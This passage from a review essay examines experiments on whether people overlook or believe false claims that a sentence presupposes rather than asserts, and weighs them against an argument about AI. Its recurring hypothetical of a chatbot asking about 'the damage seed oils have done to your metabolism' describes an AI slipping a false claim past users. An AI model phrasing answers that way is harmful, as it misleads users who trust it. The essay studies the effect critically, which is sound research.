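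The main clause always ended last, so its errors might have been easier to catch because they were more recent. Baker and Wagner's second experiment tested this explanation with short paragraphs, which 63 students could read and reread at their own pace, underlining anything false. Some students read "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing", or the same sentence with the two facts swapped. Others read versions that joined the facts with "and", which makes them equally important. Among students who knew the right answer, 69% caught an error in the subordinate clause and 80% caught one in the main clause. With "and", 78% caught an error in the first fact and 79% caught one in the second, so position alone made almost no difference.

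Baker and Wagner also asked the students afterwards which version of each fact the paragraph had contained. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, wherever the error had been. So they had probably taken in most of the errors they missed, and they had the knowledge to reject them. The argument about AI depends on this kind of failure, since a reader can't come to believe a claim she skipped.

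### The confound between focus and presupposition

In Brédart and Modolo's sentences, the presupposed part is also outside the focus. Readers could therefore have missed the error because it was presupposed or because their attention was on another part of the sentence. Giunta and colleagues raise this objection to both Hornby and Brédart and Modolo. They add that linguists disagree about whether clefts trigger presuppositions, with some treating clefts only as a way to mark the focus.

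A 1989 follow-up by Brédart and Docquier suggests that attention can account for much of the effect. They kept the grammar the same and put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. As the table shows, the gap in detection between the two versions was nearly as large as the one clefts had produced.

| Experiment | How the error was moved or marked | Missed in the background | Missed in the foreground |
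|---|---|---|---|
| Brédart and Modolo | Cleft sentences | 34.1% | 9.2% |
| Brédart and Docquier | Underlined capitals | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| Baker and Wagner, spoken sentences | Subordinate or main clause | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Baker and Wagner, paragraphs | Subordinate or main clause | 31% | 20% |

Capitals might also make people suspicious of any word printed in them, including a correct name. Büttner notes this possibility and cites experiments by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) in which capitals seemed to increase people's readiness to call a question wrong more than their ability to tell wrong questions from right ones. So the second row of the table may make attention look more important than it is.

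Baker and Wagner's result, obtained without any capitals, supports the same conclusion. People missed more errors in asides such as "which is usually associated with the Russians", even though these asides offer new information in the background and don't presuppose it. If content can escape notice without being presupposed, an experiment that only moves errors into the background can't show what presupposition adds.

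Wording that treats information as known has also helped people catch errors. Baker and Wagner describe a 1982 experiment by Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, who wrote passages in which one sentence contradicted the sentence before it. One passage mentioned fluctuations in political opinion and then stability. Readers were more likely to report the contradiction when the second sentence referred to "this" stability than when it introduced the stability as new, probably because "this" made them look back for the stability and they found fluctuations instead. A presupposition can therefore lead people to check a claim against what they have just read, even if it discourages them from checking it against general knowledge. A chatbot user might more easily notice a presupposition that contradicts the chatbot's previous paragraph than one that is false about nutrition.

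### The cat and the combs

Giunta and colleagues tried to separate presupposition from focus. They showed Italian students a *Simon's Cat* cartoon of about two and a half minutes. The students then listened to 20 recorded sentences about it and marked each one "true", "false" or "don't know". Six sentences contained the false details under study. A week later the students judged those details again without rewatching the cartoon. The analysis included 86 of the 90 students.

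In the cartoon, the cat tries to eat some toothbrushes and dislikes them. One false detail turned the toothbrushes into combs, and each student heard one of three versions, with the stress on the words in capitals:

- The CAT did not like the combs.
- The cat did not like the COMBS.
- There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM.

The first two presuppose that there were combs, which are part of the topic in the first and in focus in the second. The third asserts that there were combs. Three of the six details used definite descriptions like "the combs", and the other three used "when" clauses, as in "When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the shower", although the cat never scratches its nose.

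The researchers scored a correct answer as 1, "don't know" as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. For definite descriptions in the first week, scores were 0.33 lower when the false detail was a presupposed topic than when it was asserted (p = 0.004), and 0.31 lower when it was presupposed but in focus (p = 0.007). Putting the presupposed detail in focus barely raised scores, which suggests that lack of focus was not the whole reason they were lower.

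A drop of 0.3 could mean that 15 in every 100 students switched from correctly answering "false" to answering "true", or that 30 in every 100 switched from "false" to "don't know". In the second case, the presupposition would have made students less sure without misleading anyone. The drop probably reflects a mixture of the two.

The effect for "when" clauses in the first week was less clear. The study's estimates imply drops of about 0.19 for topics and 0.26 for focused clauses. Giunta and colleagues report no separate significance tests for these drops, and the smaller one would probably not have been significant. Students also tended to do worse on asserted events, such as the cat scratching its nose, than on asserted objects. Giunta and colleagues suggest that events are more complicated to judge, but with only three details of each kind, those three events may simply have been hard to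 remember.

### How far the result isolates presupposition

This is the most direct test of the first premise so far, and its first-week result for definite descriptions is fairly strong. It still has some of the earlier experiments' problems.

The asserted version puts the false detail in its own clause, "There were combs", so a student who remembers toothbrushes can reject it immediately. In the presupposing versions, she has to pick that claim out of a sentence about what the cat liked. Stressing "combs" doesn't entirely fix this, because the new information is then which objects the cat disliked, and the existence of the combs is still presupposed. A closer comparison would be "The cat knocked over the comb" and "The cat knocked over a comb", which differ by one word, as Loftus and Zanni's questions did.

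Whether people miss errors because a claim is presupposed or because it lacks its own clause matters more to linguists than to the argument about AI. A chatbot that asks about "the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism" presupposes the damage and also doesn't give it a clause of its own, so users could miss the error whichever feature is responsible. But the cause affects how far the result applies. If the effect comes from the missing clause, a chatbot could produce it by asserting a claim in an aside, and counting presuppositions would miss many of the sentences that people fail to check.

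A student may also answer wrongly despite noticing the error. Suppose she notices that there were no combs and then has to judge "The cat did not like the combs." She could choose "false" because there were none. She could choose "don't know" because the sentence seems neither true nor false, as many philosophers would say of "The king of France is bald" now that France has no king. She could even defend "true", since a cat can't like combs that aren't there. Or she might assume that "combs" was a careless word for toothbrushes and judge the rest of the sentence. The asserted version makes "false" the obvious answer, so some of the gap may come from students who noticed the error but weren't sure how to object. Asking students to correct each false sentence in their own words would have helped to distinguish them from those who missed the error.

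The small number of details also limits the result. Each student heard only one detail for each combination of wording and trigger, so the averages for definite descriptions compare answers about three false objects. The statistical analysis allowed for some details being harder than others, but not for presupposition having a bigger effect on some details than on others, so one unusually misleading detail could account for much of the difference. A long run of false sentences would have put students on their guard, so a short list was reasonable, but other researchers need to repeat the experiment with more details.

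### A week later

In the second week, every student heard the false details as plain assertions, such as "There were combs." The wording from the first week still made a difference for "when" clauses. Students scored 0.24 lower on details they had first heard as presupposed topics (p = 0.02) and 0.22 lower on those first presupposed in focus (p = 0.04) than on those first asserted. For definite descriptions, the drop was 0.18 for topics, which was not significant (p = 0.09), and almost zero for focused descriptions.

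Giunta and colleagues conclude from this pattern that focus protects memory against some presuppositions. In their view, stressing "combs" doesn't stop students from accepting the claim about the combs at the time, but it does stop them from coming to believe it. They suggest that accommodation may consist of two separate processes, one for accepting a claim in conversation and one for believing it. This suggestion would fit Stalnaker's distinction, though they admit that it is speculative.

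The tests don't support the conclusion that focus made a difference. The students' scores for topical and focused definite descriptions averaged −0.31 and −0.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The fact that only one version came close to differing significantly from assertion doesn't show that the two versions differ from each other. The study also found no significant evidence that focused presuppositions worked differently for "when" clauses than for definite descriptions (p = 0.18). As Giunta and colleagues say, a larger sample might show that they are right, but for now the evidence for two processes is weak.

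Even the significant results for "when" clauses are less secure than those from the first week. The study compared presupposition with assertion four times in the second week, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would leave none of the four results significant. Both first-week results for definite descriptions would remain significant after the same correction. The problem of consistency from Loftus's experiments also applies here. A student who accepted the cat's scratched nose in the first week might accept it again because she remembered her answer, in which case the second week's results mostly repeat the first's.

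The negative averages mean that students gave more wrong answers than right ones, so by the second week they were more likely to say that the combs had existed than that they hadn't. Scores for asserted objects were little better, falling by 0.39 between the two weeks and also ending slightly below zero. Noticing that a detail is false evidently doesn't guarantee that people will still reject it a week later. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from hearing the false details at all, because every student had heard all six, and some might have guessed that a bathroom contained combs anyway.

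### Newer experiments

The same team has since found the first-week effect in children. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, played short videos and spoken sentences to seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. All three groups accepted false statements more often when the false part was presupposed. Presupposed topics had a stronger effect on ten-year-olds, and possibly on seven-year-olds, than on adults. This makes it less likely that the result for the combs was a fluke, though a replication by a different laboratory with a different kind of asserted sentence would be more reassuring.

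Experiments on the word "only" use sentences in which the asserted part doesn't have its own clause. "Only the girl has a bicycle" presupposes, on a common analysis, that the girl has one and asserts that nobody else does. *Processing presupposition*, three experiments in which people compared such sentences with pictures, suggests that they evaluate the assertion first and take the presupposition for granted. If people sometimes stop after the assertion, they will miss errors in the presupposition, but evaluating the assertion first doesn't mean that they never check the presupposition.

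One recent experiment found no general advantage for presupposed claims. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, gave 200 people five short stories, each with two pieces of new information that were either asserted or presupposed. In a story about the Nazca lines, giant ancient drawings in the Peruvian desert, some readers were told directly that the lines had served as a solar calendar, while others read that many people "are still not aware" that they had. Readers then rated how true the claim was.

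Claims that readers had to infer from verbs like "know" or "be aware", or from "if it had not" sentences, were about as credible as assertions. The evidence for no difference is modest, as the data were roughly three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Claims presupposed by words like "again" and "anymore" were clearly less credible than assertions, and those presupposed by verbs like "continue" probably were too.

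If presupposing a claim generally made people less careful, we might expect them to rate presupposed claims as more credible, but they didn't. This is a weak test of the first premise, though, because most people know so little about the Nazca lines that even a careful reader would have nothing to check the calendar claim against. People who knew something about a story's topic were less likely to accept false information in it. The experiment measured how credible a claim seemed, and readers could give the same rating to a claim they had examined and one they had accepted without examining. The experiment does suggest that the choice of trigger matters, so a result for "the combs" may not apply to "again".

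In the largest of the new experiments, reported in *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026), 400 people read a short crime report and then judged whether an informant was answering a policeman truthfully. The researchers kept the trigger and the stress the same but varied the policeman's question, so that the informant's false detail was either what the policeman wanted to know or background to it. People caught fewer of the false details in the background, and took longer to catch the ones they did. The half of the participants who were working in a second language did slightly better overall. But those with the weakest command of the language showed no clear difference between background and foreground, perhaps because they couldn't easily tell which was which.

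So what a listener checks depends partly on the question she thinks the speaker is answering. This complicates the comparison between presupposition and assertion. If a user asks a chatbot for a salad dressing without seed oils, and it mentions before the recipe that these oils have damaged her metabolism, she may overlook the claim even though the chatbot asserted it. She would probably notice the same claim if she had asked whether seed oils were harming her.

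## Why presupposed content might be checked less

People miss some false details more often when a sentence presupposes them, and there are four main explanations. Listeners might pay less attention to content that seems already agreed, or put their effort into accommodating it instead of checking it. They might trust the speaker to have grounds for the claim. Or they might notice that it is false and keep quiet because objecting is awkward. More than one explanation could be true, but they differ on whether the listener ends up believing the claim, which the argument about AI depends on.

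### Less attention to content that seems agreed

In 1982 the linguist Talmy Givón included presupposed content among the things that listeners treat as unchallengeable. In *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, Lombardi Vallauri (2021) argues that an assertion puts us on our guard because it makes it obvious that somebody wants to change our beliefs. A presupposition looks like something we already know, so it doesn't seem like an attempt to persuade us. He calls this guardedness "sales-resistance", a term he takes from the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, who suggested that animals evolved to resist manipulation as well as to manipulate.

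Speech also goes by too quickly for listeners to examine all of it, and on this view a presupposition marks the part they can skim. In *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, Lombardi Vallauri proposed that presupposing first served to save listeners effort on things they already knew. Speakers could then presuppose minor news, and eventually doubtful claims they didn't want examined. He admits that this order is logical and may not be historical.

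Shallow processing can mean not fully taking in a claim, as when people read "Moses" as "Noah", or taking it in without checking it. Lombardi Vallauri's theory combines the two, since he thinks listeners grasp the main idea but miss the details that would make them doubt it. One of his examples is the car advertisement line "and I felt grown up with my first Alfa". He thinks readers absorb the idea that people who buy one Alfa Romeo go on to buy more, without asking whether they do. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence that readers absorbed this idea.

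He also cites a count he made with Viviana Masia, in which doubtful content expressed implicitly took up 21% of the text of political speeches and 0.08% of university lessons. Politicians evidently use such wording often, but this doesn't show that it works. Lecturers presumably make fewer doubtful claims of any kind.

### Effort spent on accommodation

The second explanation is that a new presupposition gives the listener extra work. When the seed-oil user reads "the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism", she searches her memory for the damage, fails to find it and adds it to her picture of the conversation. This leaves her less attention for asking whether the damage is real.

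If this explanation is right, the effect should occur only with presuppositions that are new to the listener, and distracting her should strengthen it. Presuppositions that are harder to accommodate should also be more likely to escape checking. This last prediction is awkward because it suggests that people should be less likely to question whether a colleague has a camel than whether a colleague has a cat.

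By contrast, Singh, Fedorenko and colleagues (2014), in *Accommodating presuppositions is inappropriate in implausible contexts*, found that presupposing implausible information made readers resist it more. People read short passages a piece at a time and indicated when a passage stopped making sense. In one, Bill went to a club or a circus, where either "a bouncer" or "the bouncer" argued with him. At the club, where people expect bouncers, "the bouncer" was no less acceptable than "a bouncer". At the circus, readers rejected "the bouncer" sooner and more often than "a bouncer".

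The second explanation could still hold if finding a circus bouncer implausible is already a way of checking, and accommodation distracts people only when nothing seems odd. But then the difficulty of accommodating a claim would no longer predict whether it escapes scrutiny. The result is also a problem for a strong version of the first explanation, in which people hardly look at presupposed content. However, the readers were looking for nonsense, which probably made them more alert than usual.

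### Trust in the speaker

The third explanation is that the listener trusts the speaker, which doesn't require any lapse of attention. Bob believes that Alice has a sister because he assumes that she knows her own family and is talking sensibly. Von Fintel described this kind of listener as taking a presupposition for granted instead of checking it.

The difference between presupposition and assertion has to come from a convention that speakers presuppose only what they expect nobody to dispute. Trust alone can't explain it, because people also believe what trusted speakers assert. Under this convention, "the damage" conveys that the speaker considers the damage settled, whereas asserting that there was damage leaves more room for argument. Xia, Barbu and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting presupposition failure and accommodation with EEG*, describe making listeners accommodate something surprising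 or controversial as bad conversational practice. The circus result fits this well, since "the bouncer" breaks the convention and readers balked at it.

A trusting listener may notice the presupposed claim and be able to explain later why she believed it. She should also be less willing to accept presuppositions from a speaker she considers ignorant or dishonest.

### The cost of objecting

The fourth explanation is social, since a listener has to interrupt the conversation to dispute a presupposition, with something like "Hey, wait a minute". The philosopher Rae Langton calls this blocking, because it can stop the presupposition from being accommodated. Many people, like Bob with the martini, would rather let a small falsehood pass.

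Cummins, Amaral and Katsos (2012), in *Experimental Investigations of the Typology of Presupposition Triggers*, measured how awkward it sounds to object to presupposed content. In a pilot experiment, thirty Cambridge students rated answers to questions such as "Did Julia stop smoking?" The answer "No, she smokes" accepts that Julia used to smoke, while "No, she didn't use to smoke" denies it. For "stop", "continue" and "only", the students found answers that denied the presupposition less natural and took longer to rate them. The real difference may be larger, because "No, she smokes" is itself slightly odd without "still".

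The students rated other people's objections, so the experiment doesn't show that awkwardness stops anyone from objecting. The awkwardness also varies between sentences. Cummins and colleagues point out that "I just found out that John is having an affair" presupposes the affair, yet "He isn't!" is a natural reply. "Have you stopped beating your wife yet?" is much harder to answer, because both "yes" and "no" seem to accept the accusation.

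The table compares what each explanation implies about a listener who lets a false presupposition pass.

| Explanation | Does she notice the claim? | Does she believe it? | Evidence against it would be that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attention | Perhaps only vaguely | Possibly | People catch presupposed errors as often as asserted ones |
| Effort spent on accommodation | Yes, as something new | Possibly | Distraction affects presupposed and asserted errors equally |
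| Trust in the speaker | Usually | Yes | The speaker's reliability makes no difference |
| Cost of objecting | Yes, and she knows it is false | No | People miss just as many errors when objecting is easy |

### Brain responses to new presuppositions

Researchers have tried to measure how much effort presuppositions take by using EEG, which records electrical activity from people's scalps, as they read or listen. They average the recordings over many sentences to isolate the typical response to a particular word. One such response, the N400, is a negative shift in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is unexpected or hard to connect with what came before. Another, the P600, is a positive shift that comes about 200 milliseconds later. Researchers first associated it with grammatical problems, and many now think it also reflects updating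 one's understanding of a text.

Researchers disagree about what two brain responses, the N400 and the P600, reflect. In *Event-related potentials index lexical retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) during language comprehension*, Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker (2020) link the N400 to retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 to fitting that meaning into the text. Researchers cannot tell from either response whether a reader has checked that a claim is true.

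In *Presupposition of new information as a pragmatic garden path*, Masia, Canal and colleagues (2017) gave 27 people passages containing new information that was either presupposed or asserted. One passage about Neanderthals continued with either "The migration was confirmed by a very recent article" or "There was a migration, confirmed by a very recent article". New information produced a larger N400 when it was presupposed. The researchers compare this to being led down a garden path, because readers first search their memory for the migration and then have to revise their interpretation. But "migration" also comes later in the asserted version, after words that prepare the reader for something new, so presupposition may not be the only cause.

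Domaneschi, Canal and colleagues (2017), in *N400 and P600 modulation in presupposition accommodation*, compared new presuppositions with ones the text had already established. New presuppositions produced a larger N400 followed by a larger P600, which the researchers interpret as a search for the missing information and then an update. The N400 was clearer for definite descriptions, and the P600 was stronger for verbs of change such as "stop". These results show that new presuppositions take more work to process than established ones. The experiment didn't include a version that asserted the same content, so any new information might also take more work.

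In the closest comparison, Xia and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 34 students as they read that Philip went to a pool and that "a swim instructor" or "the swim instructor" insulted him there. "The" produced a stronger negative response than "a" over the left front of the head, which the researchers associate with searching working memory. The same happened when Philip went to a laboratory, where a swim instructor would be surprising. "The swim instructor" doesn't seem odd at a pool, so readers apparently registered, without being aware of it, that he hadn't been mentioned before.

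These results make it unlikely that people simply process new presuppositions less. But noticing that the swim instructor hasn't been mentioned before is different from asking whether he exists. The user in the seed-oil example could put a lot of effort into fitting the damage into the conversation without asking whether there was any.

### Reading times and slow rejections

The evidence from reading times is less consistent. Lombardi Vallauri cites a 1982 experiment in which people processed nouns faster after "the" than after "a", which he takes as a sign of shallower processing. But people may also read something quickly because it is easy to understand, so speed doesn't show that they failed to check it.

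Schneider and colleagues seem to offer better evidence for the second explanation. In their German experiments, readers spent longer per letter on "the" than on "a", but less on "again" than on "today". In the second experiment, readers also identified a tone played just before the word appeared. The differences in reading time remained when the tone and the word came close together, and the researchers concluded that processing a presupposition trigger uses mental capacity, which is limited.

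However, dividing reading times by the number of letters could have produced these differences. In the sample sentences, the German for "the" has three letters and "a" has five, while "today" has five and "again" has six. If readers spent the same time on every word, the time per letter would be longer for "the" than for "a" and shorter for "again" than for "today". The word read fastest per letter was "freundlich" ("friendly"), which has ten letters, even though it made its sentence nonsensical. The differences also grew when the tone slowed everyone down, as they would if word length were the cause.

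Word length didn't affect responses to the tone itself in this way, and people responded no more slowly when a trigger closely followed the tone than when an ordinary word did. With "again", for example, responses averaged 801 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the ordinary alternative. So the experiment gives little reason to think that triggers use up attention people need for something else.

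Lombardi Vallauri also describes 2016 experiments in which the linguist Florian Schwarz timed people's judgments about pictures. Some people judged "The circle on the left was green", and others judged "There was a circle on the left that was green". People took longer to answer "false" than "true" for the first sentence, but about the same time to give either answer for the second. In another experiment, people also took longer to recognize that content was false when "the" presupposed it than when it was not presupposed.

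The delay may mean that people check a presupposition only after dealing with the rest of the sentence. But most still answered correctly, so they did check it. Some of the delay could also come from uncertainty about whether "false" is the right word for a sentence about a circle that isn't there, the same problem as with the cat and the combs. If people check presuppositions later, the delay could matter more in conversation, where the speaker may have moved on before the listener gets to them.

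### What readers found in political tweets

If marking something as already known is enough to reduce attention to it, every presupposition trigger should reduce attention. *Recalling presupposed information* (Masia, Garassino and colleagues, 2023) compared two triggers using tweets by Italian politicians. After each tweet, people said how certain they were that it had contained a particular piece of information. The analysis covered 117 people.

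One tweet began either "The government approved the superbonus", which asserts that a tax credit for home improvements was approved, or "The approval of the superbonus by the government", which presupposes it. For tweets like this, people had an estimated 86% chance of being certain that the tweet contained the information when it was asserted, and a 54% chance when it was presupposed. The pattern was reversed for tweets with "continue", at 53% when asserted and 61% when presupposed.

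Masia and colleagues conclude that people process definite descriptions less thoroughly than verbs of change. They think this may be because the descriptions came at the beginning of the sentence, where the topic usually goes. In that case, attention would depend more on the position of the information than on whether it was presupposed. They also admit that people may have been less certain when answering the questions about "continue" because those questions asked whether something had happened "in the past", a phrase missing from the tweets.

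The questions about definite descriptions also have a problem, because they always used the asserted wording. People who had just read "The government approved the superbonus" could match the question to the tweet almost word for word, while those who had read the definite description had to recognize a paraphrase. Remembering a claim also doesn't show that someone checked it, since a reader could be certain that the tweet mentioned the approval without ever wondering whether it had happened.

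### Whether less scrutiny can go with more effort

In 2016, Lombardi Vallauri wrote that presupposing information saves the listener effort, and that the first brain measurements confirmed this. The next year, the Neanderthal experiment, which he co-authored, found that presupposing new information requires more effort from the listener. In his 2021 article, he argues that this is compatible with less scrutiny, because the extra effort goes into searching memory and adding the missing information, which leaves less for checking. Listeners also have little reason to check something that seems already agreed, and little time to do it before the next words arrive.

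This is a reasonable proposal, but it makes the theory hard to test with brain responses. Lombardi Vallauri first took lower effort as evidence of less scrutiny and now thinks higher effort may help reduce scrutiny. He acknowledges that the experiments haven't measured scrutiny and that researchers don't yet know what it looks like in the brain. So for now, the evidence for the theory has to come from how often people miss errors.

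An experiment could test whether accommodation takes effort away from checking by recording people's brain responses to false sentences and asking them whether each sentence was true. If it does, people should miss more errors in the presuppositions that produce the largest responses, provided that all the sentences are equally plausible. If they catch those errors just as often, this part of the theory is wrong. Researchers could also have people remember a string of digits while reading, which should reduce detection of presupposed errors more than detection of asserted ones. If it reduces both equally, accommodation is probably not competing with checking for attention.

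There is already some reason to doubt that people check presupposed content less because they lack time. The extra brain responses last well under a second, but Baker and Wagner's students could read their paragraphs as slowly as they liked and still missed more errors in subordinate clauses. The comparison is imperfect because those errors were in background information that was not always presupposed. Lombardi Vallauri says that people read with habits they acquired from listening. He may be right, but a habit of not checking background information, as in the first explanation, would explain the missed errors without presuppositions using up attention.

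### Silence without belief

A user who answers "No thanks" to the seed-oil question could fit either the first or the fourth explanation. If the first is right, she hasn't thought about whether her metabolism is damaged, and she may come away vaguely believing that seed oils have harmed her. If the fourth is right, she doesn't believe the claim but doesn't bother to argue with a chatbot.

Reluctance to object can't explain most of the results on missed errors. Participants only had to mark a sentence "false" or underline a mistake, which nobody would have found rude, and researchers had often told them to look for mistakes. Nor can it easily explain Loftus's barn result, because a student who knew there was no barn but had kept quiet about it could still have answered "no" a week later.

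In ordinary conversation, awkwardness probably makes objections rarer than these experiments suggest. Silence caused by awkwardness isn't evidence that the listener believes the claim, but other people in a group might take it as agreement and believe the claim for that reason.

Inattention and trust are more likely to lead to false beliefs, and which one matters more probably depends on what the listener knows. Most students in the Reagan experiment knew the right state, so when they missed the mistake, it was probably because they weren't paying attention. But a user who knows little about seed oils could read the chatbot's question carefully, notice that it takes the damage for granted, and still believe in the damage because she trusts the chatbot to be right.

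## Whether presupposed claims are more persuasive than asserted ones

The second premise of the argument about AI is that people tend to believe content that escapes their scrutiny. Linguists who call presuppositions persuasive often have this in mind. The philosopher Marina Sbisà instead argued that presuppositions persuade because listeners supply the missing information themselves. In three experiments from 2023, readers rated messages as more persuasive when they contained new presuppositions. But those ratings don't measure belief, and when other researchers asked readers whether the claims were true, the readers were no more likely to accept presupposed claims than asserted ones.

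### Sbisà's theory

Sbisà (1999), in *Ideology and the persuasive use of presupposition*, discussed Italian newspaper headlines such as "Scalfaro too delivers an ultimatum to Bossi." Oscar Luigi Scalfaro was Italy's president and Umberto Bossi led the Northern League party. "Too" presupposes that somebody else had already given Bossi an ultimatum, but a newspaper can't count on every reader knowing that. Readers who don't know have to infer it from the headline and add it to their picture of events. Sbisà called such presuppositions "assumptions which ought to be shared", and people who follow politics presumably feel they should have known about the first ultimatum.

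Her theory predicts that a presupposition is more persuasive than an assertion only if its content is new to the reader, and that the advantage grows with how much the reader cares about the subject.

Information can be more or less new to an audience. Sbisà pointed out that speakers can be unsure what their listeners know, that listeners forget things, and that some people in an audience can know something that others don't (reported in Mazzarella and Domaneschi, 2018, *Presuppositional effects and ostensive-inferential communication*).

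Mazzarella and Domaneschi also discuss a case in which the presupposition is the main point. Somebody says that the new guy is very attractive, and a friend who wants the listener to notice that he is married replies, "Yes, and his wife is lovely too." Other linguists treat this as an exception, but Mazzarella and Domaneschi argue that speakers generally mean to communicate what they presuppose, even when it isn't the main point.

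If they or Sbisà are right, a presupposition can persuade a listener who is paying full attention. So even good evidence that presuppositions persuade wouldn't show that they do so because listeners fail to check them.

### Three German experiments

*Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* (Thoma, Becker and Kißler, 2023) tested whether presuppositions make advertisements and political statements more persuasive.

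In their first experiment, 124 people read 20 short advertisements for environmentally friendly products. One was for shampoo bars. In shortened translation, its first sentence was one of these:

- **Neutral context:** A shampoo bar can replace two plastic bottles of shampoo.
- **Supporting context:** Environmentally minded customers can replace two plastic bottles of shampoo with a shampoo bar.

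The second sentence was an instruction to readers to replace their plastic bottles with the advertised brand of shampoo bar. In half the advertisements, it included the words "auch du" ("you too"), which presuppose that other people are doing the same. Readers have little to accommodate after the supporting context, which already mentions such people, but after the neutral context they have to supply that assumption themselves.

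Each person saw five advertisements in each of the four combinations, and each product appeared in different combinations for different people. People rated each advertisement on 7-point scales for whether it made them want to buy the product, could influence consumers, was trustworthy and was relevant to them. The average of these four ratings was the advertisement's persuasiveness score.

The second experiment had 83 participants and used "again" in advertisements for health products. One advertisement said that some capsules "cover the daily need for iron again", which presupposes that the reader has been short of iron. The supporting context said that brittle hair and nails often result from iron deficiency, and the neutral context said that they seldom do.

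The third had 76 participants and compared factive verbs with verbs that don't presuppose anything about the truth of what follows. In one statement, members of the German parliament either "reveal" or "claim" that women earn less than men in the same positions. The supporting context gave the gender pay gap as 18%, while the neutral one said only that politicians discuss pay.

The table shows the average scores that the main statistical analyses imply for a reader with an average level of concern about the subject.

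| Experiment | Neutral context, no trigger | Neutral context, trigger | Supporting context, no trigger | Supporting context, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Too" | 4.38 | 4.62 | 4.34 | 4.25 |
| "Again" | 3.69 | 4.05 | 4.04 | 3.78 |
| Factive verbs | 4.37 | 4.96 | 4.27 | 4.32 |

Thoma and colleagues also analyzed each context separately, which gives slightly different gaps. After a neutral context, the trigger raised the score by 0.23 points for "too" (about a sixth of a standard deviation), 0.33 for "again" (about a quarter) and 0.59 for factive verbs (more than half). The first two gains are small. The third is larger, but it comes from the experiment in which the four ratings were least consistent with one another. After a supporting context, "too" and factive verbs made no significant difference, and "again" lowered the score by 0.26 points.

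This fits Sbisà's first prediction. The second had little support, since the advantage of new presuppositions didn't clearly depend on how much people cared about the environment, their health or feminism. Only the health experiment came close to showing this pattern. The lack of a clear pattern isn't strong evidence against her prediction, because most participants already cared about these subjects, averaging 5.9 out of 7 on environmental concern, for example.

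### What the presuppositions were compared with

As in Loftus's school bus experiment, no version asserted the presupposed content instead of presupposing it. Without "you too", the shampoo advertisement doesn't mention other people switching to shampoo bars. Without "again", the capsule advertisement doesn't suggest that the reader is short of iron. The word "claim" even suggests that the politicians may be wrong. Unsurprisingly, readers find a statement more persuasive when the writer treats it as true than when the writer leaves that open.

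For the seed-oil question, the equivalent would be to compare "Would you like tips for reversing the damage seed oils have done to your metabolism?" with "Would you like tips for improving your metabolism?" If more people accepted the first offer, it could be because only that offer includes the claim about damage, so we couldn't tell whether presupposing the claim worked better than stating it.

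"You too" also addresses the reader with a pronoun, while the other version does so only through the verb form. The pronoun could make an advertisement more appealing even if the reader never thinks about other customers.

The nearest thing to an asserted version is the supporting context with no trigger, because its first sentence states something close to the presupposed content. Compared with that, a new presupposition scored 0.28 points higher for "too" and 0.69 higher for factive verbs, but there was almost no difference for "again". That looks fairly good for presupposition. However, the contexts also differed in other ways:

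- The neutral shampoo sentence is about the product, as advertisements usually are. Thoma and colleagues think that this familiarity made such advertisements more persuasive in general. The supporting sentence also says only that customers *can* replace their bottles, so it doesn't quite assert that anybody does.
- Saying that brittle nails are seldom a result of iron deficiency isn't really neutral, because it gives readers a reason to doubt that they need iron capsules. Readers also found these advertisements less reasonable than the ones with supporting contexts.
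- It is odd to give the pay gap as 18% and then say that politicians "claim" women earn less. "Reveal" is also odd there, since the reader has just been told. Either oddity could lower the scores after supporting contexts.

So the advantage may have disappeared after supporting contexts because the sentences fitted together badly, and not because readers had nothing to accommodate.

The experiments also had no filler items to hide their purpose. In the first experiment, each person read ten advertisements with "you too" and ten without, and could have noticed the pattern. Thoma and colleagues left out fillers because pilot participants lost motivation when rating more than 24 items. They say that participants' comments gave no sign that anyone had guessed the purpose. Even so, people who rate advertisements one after another probably read them more carefully than shoppers do.

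### Whether the extra effort persuades people

In the third experiment, Thoma and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes. People spent an average of 3.8 seconds on sentences with verbs like "reveal" after a neutral context, compared with 2.6 seconds after a supporting one. The researchers took the extra time as a sign of accommodation. They concluded that presuppositions seem to persuade people because they take more effort to process, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they persuade because people process them shallowly.

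But the reading times for the other verbs fit that conclusion less well. People took longer over verbs like "claim" after a supporting context (3.2 seconds) than after a neutral one (2.5 seconds), yet that combination had the lowest average score in the experiment. Readers may have slowed down because the sentences clashed. So effort alone doesn't make a statement persuasive, though the effort of accommodation might.

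To test that, researchers would have to check whether a reader was most persuaded by the statements she took longest to accommodate. Thoma and colleagues suggest this kind of analysis for future work. They also acknowledge that accommodation might leave less attention for checking, as Lombardi Vallauri suggests. The main psychological models of persuasion don't settle the question either, because they allow people to be persuaded both by thinking hard about a message and by hardly thinking about it.

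### Rated persuasiveness and belief

A bigger problem in applying these results to the second premise is that participants rated how persuasive a whole message was and were never asked whether they believed what it presupposed. Only one of the four questions was about trustworthiness. A reader could find the "you too" advertisement motivating, and expect it to work on other shoppers, without forming any view about how many people use shampoo bars.

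Conversely, somebody might dislike the capsule advertisement, rate it poorly and still start to wonder whether she is short of iron. That suspicion is the important result for the argument about AI.

People also gave their ratings immediately, so the experiments can't show whether any effect lasted. Thoma and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how persuasive people said the messages were, not whether the messages persuaded them. They recommend measuring changes in people's opinions or choices.

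### When readers judged the claim itself

*The weight of words*, the experiment with the Nazca lines, avoids two of these problems because it compared presupposed claims with asserted ones and asked readers to rate the claims themselves. Readers rated sentences such as "The Nazca lines were used as a kind of calendar" from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

Claims presupposed with factive verbs were about as credible as asserted claims. The estimated difference was 1.4 points in favor of presupposition, but the plausible range was from 4.5 points less credible to 7.3 points more, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

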